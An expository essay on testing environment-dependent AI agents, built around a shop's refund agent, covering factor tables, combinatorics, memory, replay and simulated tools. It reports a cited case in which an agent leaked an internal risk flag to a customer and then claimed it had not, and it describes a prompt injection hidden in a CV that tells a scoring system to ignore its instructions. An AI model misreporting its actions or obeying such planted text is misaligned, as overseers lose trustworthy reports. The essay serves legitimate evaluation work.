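# Testing AI systems whose behaviour depends on their environment and on other systems

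## Why an AI system behaves differently in different surroundings

An AI agent is a computer system in which a trained model chooses one action after another to pursue a goal, and ordinary software carries them out. Companies use agents to write code, search archives and answer customers. An agent's behaviour depends on its model, but also on the documents it retrieves, the services it calls, the notes it has kept from earlier work and the people who write to it. Two copies of an agent with the same model and instructions can treat the same request differently because one of them found an old document. Every test of an agent takes place in particular surroundings, so testers have to consider how far the result applies in others.

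### The parts of the system

The *model* is the trained component that turns input into output. In most agents today it is a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. It cannot look anything up or pay anyone without a *harness*, the software around the model, which many sources call a "scaffold". *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) lists four things a harness has to do: run a loop in which the model reasons, acts and takes in the result; give the model tools; manage what text goes into the model's input at each step; and apply some control, such as a limit or a check, that does not depend on the model obeying instructions. Testers also use the word in "evaluation harness", which is separate software that runs their tests and collects the scores.

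An *agent* is a model and its harness together, and a test of an agent always tests the two in combination, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. The *environment* is everything outside the agent that can change what it receives or what its actions do. The *deployed system* is the whole in use: agents, tools, data, safeguards, other connected systems and the people involved. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinctions and argues that each level adds difficulties that tests of the level below cannot reveal.

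### One refund request

Suppose a shop runs an agent that handles refund requests. The agent can look up a customer's record, search the shop's policy documents, call a payment service and save notes for later sessions. A customer writes that she does not like her new headphones and wants her $80 back.

The harness first assembles the model's input: the shop's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, any saved notes about this customer (there are none yet) and her message. The model outputs a request to look up her record. The harness runs the lookup and adds the result to the input: one pair of headphones, $80, paid by card, delivered 20 days ago. The model then outputs a request to search the policy documents for the refund period. The search returns the current policy, which allows refunds for 30 days after delivery. Only 20 days have passed, so the model outputs a call to the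 payment service to refund $80. The service returns a confirmation, and the agent tells the customer the money is on its way and saves a note that it has refunded the headphones.

Now suppose one condition is different, and the search returns an old document that gives the shop's former 14-day limit and that nobody removed when the rule changed. The two runs can be identical up to this point, but they differ almost entirely afterwards. Because 20 days exceeds the 14-day limit, the agent makes no call to the payment service. It politely refuses the customer under a rule no longer in force, and the saved note records that she asked too late. If she writes again next week, the harness puts that note into the model's input before the agent has looked anything up, and the agent may well refuse her again because of it, even if somebody has deleted the old document by then.

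The old document is a realistic example. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) tests customer-support agents with this kind of clutter because, in real support work, superseded drafts stay searchable long after a rule has changed.

Testers call a condition that can vary a *factor* and each of its values a *level*. Here the policy document is a factor with the levels "current" and "outdated", and the payment service's response is another, with levels such as "confirmed" and "error". An *interaction* is an effect that appears only when certain levels of two or more factors occur together. The refund case contains an interaction between the policy document and the age of the order. The outdated document leads to a wrong decision only between day 15 and day 30, because both documents would have allowed the refund at 10 days and ruled it out at 40. A tester who tried the outdated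 document on a 10-day-old order and the current document on a 20-day-old order would have recorded two correct results and had no reason to suspect a problem.

To call a result correct, a tester needs a *test oracle*, a rule or judge that decides whether a behaviour was acceptable. Anthropic distinguishes what an agent reports from the state of the world when it stops. For example, an agent can say it has booked a flight when no booking exists in the database. The oracle for the refund agent should therefore probably check the payment records for one refund of $80 rather than the agent's message. This check still depends on someone having decided what the right answer was. An oracle that compared the agent's reply with the document the agent had retrieved would pass the wrongful refusal, because the agent followed that document faithfully.

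### How the surroundings get into the behaviour

What changed in the refund case was one retrieved text, and every later step changed with it. The reason lies in the loop. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write out the *trajectory*, the sequence of steps, tool calls and results in one run, as

τ = C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ G_K ⊕ R_K

C₁ is the opening input, G₁ to G_K are the model's outputs at steps 1 to K, R₁ to R_K are the environment's responses, and ⊕ joins pieces of text end to end. The formula fits harnesses that only add to the record, but many also trim or summarise it. The model produces each G from everything to the left of it. In the refund case, R₁ is the customer record and R₂ is the policy document. If R₂ is different, G₃, the call to the payment service, can change or disappear. Each response answers the output before it, so if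 G₃ changes, R₃ changes too, and so do the later steps. A small early error can grow in the same way, because later steps build on it.

The agent also selects part of its own input. It found the policy document with its own search words, and other words might have fetched something else. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), researchers at Adobe, tested a deployed agent that answers questions from product documentation. They asked it each question ten times, keeping the model, tools and documents fixed. For a question about administrative reporting, the agent issued four searches at once in one run, some of them on audit logs and analytics, and three narrower searches in another, so it had different pages to answer from. Runs diverged most often in what the agent looked up.

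This makes it hard for a tester to identify what caused a result. She can hold the customer's message and the list of tools constant, but not the text the tools return, because that depends on what the agent asks for. If she swaps in a longer policy document to test whether length matters, the agent may search twice instead of once. If it then refuses the refund, the cause could be the length or what the second search returned. Richard and colleagues make this point about agents that choose which military sensors to query, and it applies equally to a shop's agent.

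A language model may treat retrieved text as instructions. In ordinary database software, a programmer can keep commands and data strictly apart, so a customer whose surname looks like a command causes no harm. Language models have no such separation and predict what comes next from a single stream of text, as David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In his example, a candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to ignore its instructions and approve the application, and the system may comply. He doubts that anyone will ever solve this problem completely.

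Text in an AI system's surroundings can change its behaviour even when nobody is attacking it. For example, an old policy document might contain a line meant for human staff, such as "during the sale, approve all refunds without checking the date". A person who knew the date would see that the sale was over, but the refund agent may follow the line because it receives it as input text, much like the shop's instructions.

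Memory carries the effects of one session into the next. Richard and colleagues observe that an agent that retains what it has encountered is no longer quite the system somebody tested a week earlier, although nobody has declared a change. The agent's notes can also change over time. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) traces notes through repeated rounds of rewriting, in which plans and uncertain events gradually come to be recorded as facts. In one case, a person's plan to set up an academy became a statement that she was already building it. Notes can affect an agent's behaviour even when they are not about the task at hand. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents with no memory, neutral memories and biased memories, and found that the biased memories shifted the values that agents put into their tool calls in every model tested.

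An accurate memory of an earlier session can lead an agent to make a mistake. In *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), an agent scheduled an event through a calendar service that expected the participants in a field named "attendees". The service then renamed the field "guests". The agent's input for the next request included the updated tool description, but the agent still wrote "attendees". The service accepted the call, ignored the unrecognised field and stored an event with no participants, and the agent reported success. An agent without the earlier session followed the description and used the correct name.

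This too is an interaction, because the failures came from combining old experience with a new interface. Experienced agents succeeded when the service stayed the same, and agents with no experience nearly always coped with whichever version they met, provided the documentation was complete. Where the documentation left gaps, Xu and colleagues found that agents succeeded by relying on valid experience. Erasing the refund agent's memory between sessions would therefore make it easier to test but often worse at its job.

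Two runs can differ even when every test condition is held constant. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and a setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature zero, it should always pick the most likely token, so identical runs should match, but in practice they can still differ. Computers round their arithmetic, and the rounding can vary with the hardware and with how many requests a server processes together. When two tokens are almost tied, a small difference in rounding can change which one ranks first.

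Bjarnason and colleagues observed this when they ran one model twice, at temperature zero, on a programming task from Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then, in one run, the model planned to search for a particular piece of code. It looked in a single file, inserted its change in the wrong place and broke the program. In the other run, it planned to check the source code generally, searched a whole directory and solved the task. Likewise, a single correct refund proves little more than that a correct run is possible.

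Last, other people sometimes change the harness. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the models: a lower default for how much the model reasons, an instruction to keep answers short, and a bug. Engineers had meant to discard old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour, but the code discarded it again at every turn, so the agent carried on without a record of why it had done what it had done. The bug got past code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. The engineers struggled to reproduce it, partly because it appeared only in stale sessions and an unrelated change to the display suppressed it in most command-line sessions.

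In that case, the company that ran the agent had also made the change, but connected services are often changed by someone else. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined the published histories of 515 servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. Of the tools in the initial versions, 32.5 per cent had been modified by the latest version and another 22.1 per cent were gone. An agent knows its tools only through text (names, descriptions, lists of parameters), and *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) treats the wording itself as a condition that can disrupt an agent's calls even when the tool works exactly as before. If the payment company renames a field tonight, the refund agent may behave differently tomorrow even though its version number is the same.

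### What ordinary software shares with this

Much of the above would be familiar to anyone who has run a large website. Ordinary programs also break when another company changes its service, when two settings in a configuration file conflict, or when a database contains old data. Nobody has ever tested ordinary software under all its conditions either. Testers instead divide the possible inputs into *equivalence classes*, groups that the program should treat alike, and try a few from each. For a program with a fixed 30-day rule, an order delivered 20 days ago and one delivered 21 days ago belong to the same class, and a tester who doubts this can read the code.

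Machine learning had weakened this method even before agents appeared. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, list the reasons: chance affects the results, a complete oracle is often unavailable, behaviour shifts with the training data, and counting which lines of code the tests have run gives little assurance about a system that depends so heavily on data. Agents weaken the method further because their behaviour is a whole trajectory. Two similar requests can lead an agent through different tools and documents, so testing one no longer shows how it will handle the other. Richard and colleagues reach that conclusion mostly by reasoning from the nature of agents, without experiments of their own, but the two Django runs are rather good evidence for it because their requests were identical.

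An older study gives some idea of how much testers missed even in a simpler kind of system. *Understanding the Complexity and Its Impact on Testing in ML-Enabled Systems* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) analysed Rasa 3.0, an open-source system for building chatbots that companies such as Airbus used in customer service. Rasa had 29 components, 15 of which used machine learning and contained 23 models in total. One component split a customer's sentence into words, others worked out what the customer wanted or picked out places and prices, and others chose the reply. Developers selected components in a configuration file. Cao and colleagues read the source code and documentation and found 43 patterns in how components affected one another, which came to 230 instances once they had filled in the actual components.

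Some of these interactions were hidden. For example, one component, RegexFeaturizer, marked words that matched set patterns, and another, CRFEntityExtractor, used those marks when picking out names and prices, but the documentation did not mention this link. A developer who removed RegexFeaturizer could have made CRFEntityExtractor worse without knowing why.

Cao and colleagues then ran Rasa's own 461 tests and logged which components ran together. The tests did very well by the usual measure, executing 93.2 per cent of the program's statements. But they covered only 30 of the 199 interaction instances that the researchers could check (15.1 per cent), and 18 of the 37 patterns. Even this count was generous, because an instance qualified if its components ran in the same test, whether or not the test examined what passed between them. Coverage was low because only 65 of the tests (14.1 per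 cent) ran a component together with the ones that fed it. The others ran a component, or part of one, alone. For example, the tests for the components that chose the reply used customer intentions that developers had typed in by hand, so those components were never tested on real mistakes made by earlier components.

The worst gap in the tests involved components that checked whether an earlier component had been confident enough, and could switch to a fallback if it had not. The tests covered none of the fifty instances that concerned these components.

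Rasa is only one system, and an untested interaction is not necessarily faulty. But Rasa's configuration file fixed in advance which component fed which, so the list of interactions to test was finite, however tedious to compile. The refund agent's testers lack this advantage because the agent decides the order of its steps as it runs, and much of what it interacts with (the old policy document, last week's note, the payment company's next release) is not listed in any configuration file.

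## Listing the conditions that matter and counting their combinations

No configuration file lists everything the refund agent may meet, so its testers have to write the list themselves. Ostrand and Balcer described the usual procedure in 1988 in *The Category-Partition Method for Specifying and Generating Functional Tests*. A test engineer works through a program's specification, notes which characteristics of the inputs and environment could matter, divides each into a few kinds of value, and lets a tool combine them into tests. An agent's testers can do much the same, but they first have to decide exactly what they are testing and in what conditions it should work.

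### Deciding what to test and where it should work

The shop could test the model, the agent or the deployed system. To test the model, a tester pastes the policy and the customer's record into its input and reads the reply. This test involves no payment service, so payment failures can't occur. To test the agent, she keeps the harness at one version and varies what surrounds it. In a test of the deployed system, anything that can differ between real requests counts as a condition, including which harness version is running and whether a second agent checks each refund before the shop pays it.

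The shop chooses to test the deployed system because it wants to know how often customers get the wrong answer. A refusal based on the old 14-day document therefore counts as a failure of the deployed system, even though the agent read the document correctly.

Next, the testers declare the *operating domain*, the range of conditions in which the system should work. The idea comes from self-driving cars, where engineers call it the operational design domain. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes the standard definition, which includes geography, time of day and road features.

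Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, extended the idea to AI systems in general. She argues that nobody can assess the risks of a general-purpose model for every possible use, and that safety engineers in other fields don't attempt this. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and have no procedure for certifying aircraft in general. Khlaaf proposes describing a domain under five headings: the application, the people involved, how harm could enter or spread, protected characteristics such as age and language, and the assets at stake. She offers no experiments, and the headings are too broad to test against directly, but they are a useful reminder for a tester who is thinking only about refunds and might forget that some customers write in Spanish.

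The shop declares that its system handles written requests in English or Spanish, each about one delivered order that cost at most $500. Test results then hold, at best, inside that domain. Under the proposal in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), every guarantee that depended on the domain lapses once an agent leaves it, and the agent should switch to a safe response that its designers planned in advance, such as handing over to a human. The domain covers permission as well as ability. For example, a robot may be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor but be outside its domain at an hour when the hospital forbids it.

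The safe response to a request in French is to pass it to the shop's staff. The testers still have to check that this happens, because the system can fail to detect that a request is outside its domain. The tests should therefore include a few requests just outside the domain.

### The factor table

The testers then go through what can vary inside the domain and settle on eight factors.

| Factor | Levels | Number of levels |
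|---|---|---|
| Request type | whole order; one item of several; no order named; question only | 4 |
| Record state | delivered up to 14 days ago; delivered 15 to 30 days ago; delivered over 30 days ago; already refunded | 4 |
| Payment response | confirmed; error; no reply | 3 |
| Policy document | current; outdated; both | 3 |
| Memory | no note; correct note; wrong note | 3 |
| Language | English; Spanish | 2 |
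| Harness version | present; new | 2 |
| Second checking agent | absent; present | 2 |

The successful headphones refund had one combination of conditions from this table: a whole order, delivered 15 to 30 days ago, with a confirmed payment, the current policy, no note, English, the present harness and no checking agent. The wrongful refusal started with the same conditions except for the policy document.

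Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) point out in *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* that a tester making a table like this has to divide continuous quantities into levels, as this table does with the days since delivery, and has to know that a factor exists before she can list it. No procedure guarantees that she will know of every factor. The Claude Code bug described earlier appeared only in sessions that users had left idle for over an hour. Idle time is easy to leave off a list, and it is missing from the shop's table too.

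### Where to cut a factor into levels

A level such as "delivered 15 to 30 days ago" is an equivalence class. Software often breaks at the edges between such classes, and *Understanding on the Edge* (2026) calls testing at these *boundary values* a textbook technique for that reason. For the refund period, a tester would choose days 14, 15, 30 and 31 over days 7, 22 and 45.

The cut at day 14 is easy to miss. The current policy sets a single limit of 30 days, so a tester who read only that document would put every order up to day 30 in one class. If she tried only a 10-day-old order from that class, she would not see the outdated document cause a wrong refusal. To cut in the right place, she needs the limits in every document the agent might retrieve, including forgotten ones.

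Richard and colleagues give a more dangerous example of a bad division, from an imagined military operation. An agent proposes two reassignments. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit screening the main force an hour before that force goes into action. A tester who classifies actions by type puts both in the same class and tests one of them.

In a conversation, the right class for a request can also depend on what happened earlier. Suppose a bank's policy allows one increase to a card's cash limit in 24 hours. If the agent grants an increase at nine o'clock, it has to refuse an identical request at ten. *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that an agent's boundaries can depend on the conversation's history as well as on input values. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*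 (2026) notes that classical boundary analysis doesn't cover this dependence on history, because it varies the inputs of a single call.

Lin and colleagues looked for such boundaries in the agent's own replies, since an agent that refuses a request often states the rule it is applying. A language model turned each rule into a test, then wrote variations that each changed one thing, such as leaving out a detail or approving only part of a proposed change. In one experiment, 126 rules and 91 kinds of variation gave 11,466 pairs, but a run could try at most 400. In a simulated shop, a human expert confirmed nine failures by the agent, seven of them in the varied tests. The researchers also made eight faulty copies of the shop's agent, each with one policy rule changed, and the tests detected only four of the changes. Rules that the agent never mentions are particularly hard to find with this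 method.

Tool inputs also need dividing. *INTENTEST* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into valid values, invalid values and requests that leave something out. For a month, 1 to 12 are valid, 13 is invalid, and "last month" depends on the context. In one smart lock case, a user asked to give a guest access every week, which the tool did not support, and the agent granted permanent access instead of refusing.

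Feng and colleagues then checked how many of their classes two existing benchmarks covered. For an email tool, 60 test cases covered 4 of 35 classes. For a web search tool, all 100 test cases fell into one of six classes, so they reveal little about the other five. The exact shares do not mean much, because the researchers drew up the classes themselves, with a language model's help, and the benchmarks had other purposes.

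A more serious problem is that agents did not always treat requests in the same class the same way. Feng and colleagues reworded requests without changing what the user wanted and tried up to five versions in each class. An agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model of the time, failed at least once in 61 per cent of the classes of valid requests to finance tools. Today's models would probably do better, but wording is still another factor, and unlike the month, it has no obvious set of levels.

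A tester could ask a language model to choose the values, but she should check what it leaves out. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) examined tests that language models had written for ordinary functions. The tests covered about 93 per cent of the required true-or-false values, which are easy to read off the code, but only 39 per cent of the empty values, 35 per cent of the missing ones and 24 per cent of the negative ones. The shop's table has a similar gap, because it has no level for a policy search that finds nothing.

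### Counting the combinations

Some combinations cannot occur, and the testers strike them out. Ostrand and Balcer used constraints of this sort to keep the number of tests under control. For example, if the present harness could not connect to a checking agent, a quarter of the shop's combinations would disappear. In fact both versions can connect to one, and all the other levels can occur together too, so the count is

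4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 3,456.

The list could be shortened further, to 2,016 combinations, but this is safe only if the agent already pays only when it should, which is one of the things the tests are supposed to find out. If an order is too old, or the shop has already refunded it, or the customer has only asked a question, a correct agent never calls the payment service, so the service's response should not matter. This applies to 2,160 of the combinations, and the shorter list would keep one payment response instead of three for each of these cases. But the response does matter if the agent wrongly makes a payment, because it may pay a second time if no reply arrives.

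One run per combination is not enough, because runs under identical conditions can give different results. Ten runs per combination makes 34,560 runs in total. If each run takes a minute, doing them one after another takes 24 days, but a team with enough computers could finish in a weekend. Testing the eight factors alone is therefore manageable, though expensive.

A few more factors make the full list impractical. Suppose the testers add the tone of the message, the length of the conversation, the time since the customer last wrote and the value of the order, with three levels each. Each factor triples the number of combinations, so the total rises from 3,456 to 279,936, and the time needed to run each combination ten times rises from 24 days to more than five years.

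Connecting a second system multiplies the first system's number of combinations by the second's. If the shop's system exchanges messages with a supplier's system that has eight factors of the same sizes, the two together have 3,456 × 3,456 combinations, or about 11.9 million. Lanus and colleagues, who use a network of satellites as their example, also note that the number of possible tests grows exponentially with the number of agents.

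These figures cover only the conditions the testers set up, and the agent then chooses its own steps. If it can take any of five actions at each of ten steps, a single combination of conditions allows 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, paths. Most of these make no sense, such as searching the policy ten times in a row, and the headphones refund needed far fewer than ten steps. The number of paths an agent might realistically take is therefore much smaller, but nobody can work it out in advance.

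### Why a sample is harder to justify

Testers run some of the combinations and draw conclusions about the rest. They might use a covering array to ensure that every pair of levels occurs together in at least one test, or choose tests according to a usage profile, which records how often each condition occurs in real use. With either method, the conclusions depend on what the testers assume about the system.

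To identify those assumptions, Richard and colleagues collected 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mainly American, British and NATO ones, and worked out what each practice takes for granted about the system being tested. They found eight assumptions and argue that agents weaken all of them. They acknowledge that classified or informal practice may be better than the public documents suggest.

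One assumption is that the system's behaviour has bounds and that testers can divide it into equivalence classes. The refund agent's behaviour is a whole trajectory, so a run can end in the right refund even after a serious mistake, such as opening another customer's record. The tester therefore has to classify trajectories as well as requests, and to set rules for an acceptable trajectory: the agent looks up the order before paying, pays at most once and opens nobody else's record. Richard and colleagues describe researchers moving towards sampling classes of permissible trajectories instead of inputs or outputs. Such rules are fairly easy to write for refunds but much harder for an agent that plans a military campaign, because several very different plans may be acceptable.

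An agent's tools also determine what it can do, whatever its owners intended. If the payment tool accepts any amount, the agent can issue a $5,000 refund even though nobody at the shop has authorised one.

Testers also assume that they can specify the inputs when they design a test, but an agent may choose some of its own inputs. For the "outdated" level in the shop's table, the tester can put the old document in the archive, but the agent's search may never find it. The run then belongs under "current", whatever her plan recorded, so she needs to log what the agent actually read. Richard and colleagues imagine a naval agent that decides where its picture of the sea has gaps and which sensors to query to fill them. If the agent overlooks a gap, it also fails to collect the information that would have exposed the mistake. Checking the format of incoming text does not solve the problem either,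 because a well-formed page can still contain instructions.

The third assumption is that the system's connections are fixed before release, so the tools, services and databases in the test are the ones it will have in use. Many agents can gain tools or helper agents after release. In one of Richard and colleagues' examples, an allied country connects its own system to a coalition's, bringing its own rules of engagement and chain of authority. The list of connections the testers certified is then out of date.

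The shop would face a smaller version of this if someone gave the refund agent a tool for tracking parcels. The tool would add a factor with three levels, so the table would grow from 3,456 combinations to 10,368. It would also affect the tests the shop has already run, because the model's input in those tests didn't include the new tool's description.

Testers rely on the other five assumptions when they repeat tests, reuse old results, judge behaviour, combine components or count on human oversight:

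- Repeated runs are independent draws from one stable process. An agent that keeps notes breaks this unless the tester resets its memory before each run.
- Results remain valid until somebody declares a change.
- The goal stays the same from the design of the test to the end of the run. An agent with instructions to settle complaints quickly might drift into refusing refunds because refusals are quicker.
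- A component that worked alone will work the same way once it is connected to others.
- A human supervisor understands the system well enough to step in, and has the time and authority to do so. If a supervisor approves nearly every refund, the agent may be reliable or the supervisor may have stopped reading, and the approval rate alone cannot tell the shop which.

### How much of the harness developers test

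The harness provides some direct evidence of how well developers test for open-ended inputs, since it is ordinary software and ought to be the easiest part to test. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran the developers' own tests for ten widely used open-source agents and measured how much of the code those tests executed. They focused mainly on code that depends on the model's output, such as the lines that read a tool request and determine whether to carry it out. They found this code by tracing each output through the program.

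On average, the tests executed 44 per cent of the lines in this code and 41 per cent of its branches (the alternative routes at each decision). A test can execute a line without detecting a mistake in it, so the researchers also planted small faults in the code. The tests detected 34 per cent of these faults on average.

Xiong and colleagues then examined a random sample of 700 decision points. The developers' tests had tried every outcome at 25.57 per cent of these points, some outcomes at 24.57 per cent, and none at 49.86 per cent. Coverage was better where the possible inputs were few and explicit. Tests had tried every outcome for 43 per cent of decisions about the contents of tool requests, which usually follow a set format, but for 18 per cent of decisions about free text from the model. The researchers suggest that open-ended values are harder to list and so harder to test. The figures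 fit this explanation, but the researchers did not test it separately.

Coverage varied widely around these averages. In the code that depends on the model's output, the tests executed 5 per cent of the lines in RD-Agent, which automates data research, and 93 per cent in Kimi Code, a programming agent. Code that depends on a language model can therefore have high test coverage. Kimi Code's developers had built reusable fake models and fake servers that produce realistic sequences of replies, which made it easy to write tests for awkward situations.

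These figures cover only the harness, and since all ten projects relied heavily on fake models, we can learn little from them about how well a real model chooses its actions. But the gaps did contain real bugs. Xiong and colleagues built a tool that generates tests for this kind of code, and it found 88 unreported bugs, 69 of which developers had confirmed by the time the study appeared. One was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. Before saving a record of its work, the program removed passwords and other secrets from text and simple lists. The developers had missed one level (in the factor table's sense), lists inside other lists, so any secret in those stayed in the saved file.

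### A space bounded well enough to sample

Richard and colleagues accept the obvious reply to these numbers, that exhaustive testing was never the standard. They write that established methods do not need a list of every possible behaviour, only a space bounded well enough for a sample to represent the whole.

This seems right, and it means that a large count is not an objection in itself. A function that adds two 32-bit whole numbers has about 18 quintillion possible pairs of inputs, but a tester can reasonably stop after a few dozen because she can read the code and see that it treats every pair in the same way. The refund system has only 3,456 combinations in its table, but she can't read any code to learn whether the model will treat a correct note in Spanish like a correct note in English, so she needs other grounds for generalising from her tests.

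One way to get them is to change the system so that there is less to generalise about. If the payment tool rejects anything over $500, larger refunds are impossible whatever the model outputs. A fixed list of approved tools keeps out any new tool until the system has been retested. If the shop deletes its old policy documents and confirms they are gone, the policy factor has only one level and the number of combinations falls from 3,456 to 1,152. Deleting the documents is probably a better use of time than testing the other 2,304 combinations.

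The car industry offers a model for what remains. Its engineers draw test scenarios from the declared operating domain and claim coverage of that domain only. Richard and colleagues think a similar approach could work for military agents, but warn that an enemy's actions are much harder to specify in advance than the weather and the type of road.

The shop is somewhere in between. Most of its customers are honest, but any of them can type anything, and a few will look for wording that gets them money they are not owed. No factor table can list those messages, so the shop has to rely mainly on software limits that hold whatever a customer writes. Its assurance case, the argument linking its tests to its claims, should state plainly that the 3,456 combinations do not include such messages.

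## Building a test environment that resembles the real one

To test one combination from the factor table, the testers have to make all its conditions occur together. They can't ask the payment company to stop replying just as a Spanish-speaking customer writes about a 20-day-old order, so they need an environment they control. But the results are useful only if the agent behaves there much as it would in the shop.

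### Live, copied and simulated tools

The live system is the most realistic place to test, but the agent's actions there have real effects. If the testers ran every combination ten times, a correct agent would call the payment service in 12,960 of the 34,560 runs. At $80 a refund, those calls would cost the shop more than $1 million.

Live services also change between tests. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) repeated 246 recorded agent runs on live servers. Of the 938 calls that went through, only 33 per cent gave the same result as before. Almost all the others still worked but returned something different. Results were identical for 90 per cent of calls to software development tools, but for only 19 to 25 per cent of searches of research and government sources. If a tester runs the present harness on live services this week and the new harness next week, any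 difference in results may come from the services.

An isolated copy runs the shop's own software on separate machines, with a copy of its database and no connection to customers. Because the software is the same, it should behave as it does in the real shop, even in ways nobody documented, as long as the settings and computing resources are similar. The testers can reset the copy after each run. But the shop cannot copy the payment company's servers, so it needs a substitute for at least the payment tool.

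The substitute is usually a simulated tool, a small program that accepts the same calls as the real service and returns answers the testers have prepared. Testers can make it return an error as easily as a confirmation, but it reproduces only the behaviour its programmers knew about. In the earlier calendar example, the real service accepted a call with an outdated field name and silently dropped the participants. If a simulated calendar had rejected unknown fields, it would have returned an error, the agent might well have corrected the name, and the testers would have missed the failure.

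### Replaying a recorded run

Testers can also record what the real tools returned in one run and play it back in later ones. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents software that saves the input and output each time an agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses a route. In a full replay, each step returns its saved output, so the run repeats exactly without any new model calls.

A recording of the headphones refund contains one customer record, one search result (the current policy) and one payment confirmation, so it covers one of the 3,456 combinations. A full replay tests only the code that connects the steps, not the model, because the model's outputs are part of the recording.

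To test the model, the tester has to run it live and give it the recorded tool responses. This works until the agent requests something not in the recording. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) describes an agent that quarantined the same faulty trading record in all three of its runs. In the first run, it consulted earlier fixes twice and escalated the case to a human. In the other two, it consulted earlier fixes three times and never escalated. A recording of the first run has no response for the third consultation.

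Researchers handle such gaps in different ways. Kamiński and colleagues return an error, so an agent that finds a new but valid route fails the task. They accept this because every model then faces the same environment. Chawla and Koul stop the replay if a step occurs more or fewer times than it did in the recording, but this check misses changes in the order of steps. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) switch to the live tools once the agent departs from the recording. The run can continue, but the conditions are no longer fixed, and a refund agent connected to the live payment service could pay out real money.

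Replay works better for checking that a known mistake cannot happen again. In one of Chawla and Koul's six test incidents, an agent used an order's identification number as the refund amount. A developer can add a limit to the payment tool, replay the recording up to the payment call, and then run the new version of the tool on that call. The researchers made 192 small changes to the repaired tools in their six incidents to see whether such tests would detect them. The tests detected 51, and none of the changes they missed let the recorded mistake through. But 110 of the changes were undetectable by any test built from these recordings, because each recording contains only one input. For example, a recorded refund of $10,000 cannot show whether a $500 limit also blocks a refund of exactly $500.

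The shop's testers can therefore use recordings to re-test past incidents, but they need simulated tools and an isolated copy to test most of the factors in the table.

### Singapore's guidance and its joint test with Korea

Singapore's AI Safety Institute (AISI) published advice on setting up such an environment in July 2026. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends four practices:

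- **Access.** Testers should reach the system as its users do, with the same tools, safeguards and filters. The shop's testers would write through its contact form instead of pasting messages into the model's input.
- **Memory.** The environment should include stored notes and earlier conversations that could affect behaviour. For the "wrong note" level, the testers have to put a wrong note where the harness would normally find one.
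- **Tools and external services.** The test versions should connect to the agent and answer it as the real ones do.
- **Isolation.** Tests should not affect live systems in unexpected ways.

The guidance contains no experiments, but it refers to a joint exercise in which the Singaporean and Korean institutes tried to follow similar principles. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The institutes agreed on 12 routine office and customer-service tasks, including a refund request, and tested whether three agents could complete them without mishandling private data. No one attacked the agents. Each institute built its own harness and environment and ran every agent ten times on every task, for a total of 720 runs.

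Most tools were simulated or ran on local machines, which let the testers set dates and records to fit the scenario. Slack, a workplace messaging service, was hard to imitate, so the agents used a real Slack workspace. A language model played the user. Another copy of that model judged each run against a list of specific yes-or-no criteria, and people checked a tenth of the runs.

The table gives the share of runs that met every criterion for both correctness and safety.

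| Agent and tasks | Singapore's environment | Korea's environment |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, Singapore's six tasks | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Model B, Singapore's six tasks | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Model C, Singapore's six tasks | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Model A, Korea's six tasks | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Model B, Korea's six tasks | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Model C, Korea's six tasks | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Five of the six pairs are within five percentage points, closer than one might expect from two separately built environments. But Model B's score on Singapore's tasks fell 23 points when it was run in Korea's environment. It is unclear which difference caused the drop, because the harnesses, the tools and the way the simulated user joined the conversation all differed.

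In one run of the refund task, the customer's record contained an internal risk flag, and the policy required the agent to pass the case to a supervisor without mentioning the flag. The agent worked this out correctly, but then listed the flag in its message to the customer and afterwards stated that it had not revealed it. A tester who read only the agent's own account would have marked this run as a pass.

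The simulated users also made up information. In a flight-booking task, an agent said it could not find the reservation, and the simulated user invented a confirmation number and flight times, which the agent then used. Giving the simulated user more facts about its situation reduced this problem.

### Making the tools fail

Most of the factor table's payment levels are failures, and the testers produce them by *fault injection*: software between the agent and a tool changes, delays or withholds the tool's reply. For the headphones refund, they might inject these faults:

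| Fault | What the agent receives | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout before payment | No reply, and no refund has happened | Check the payment's status, then try again |
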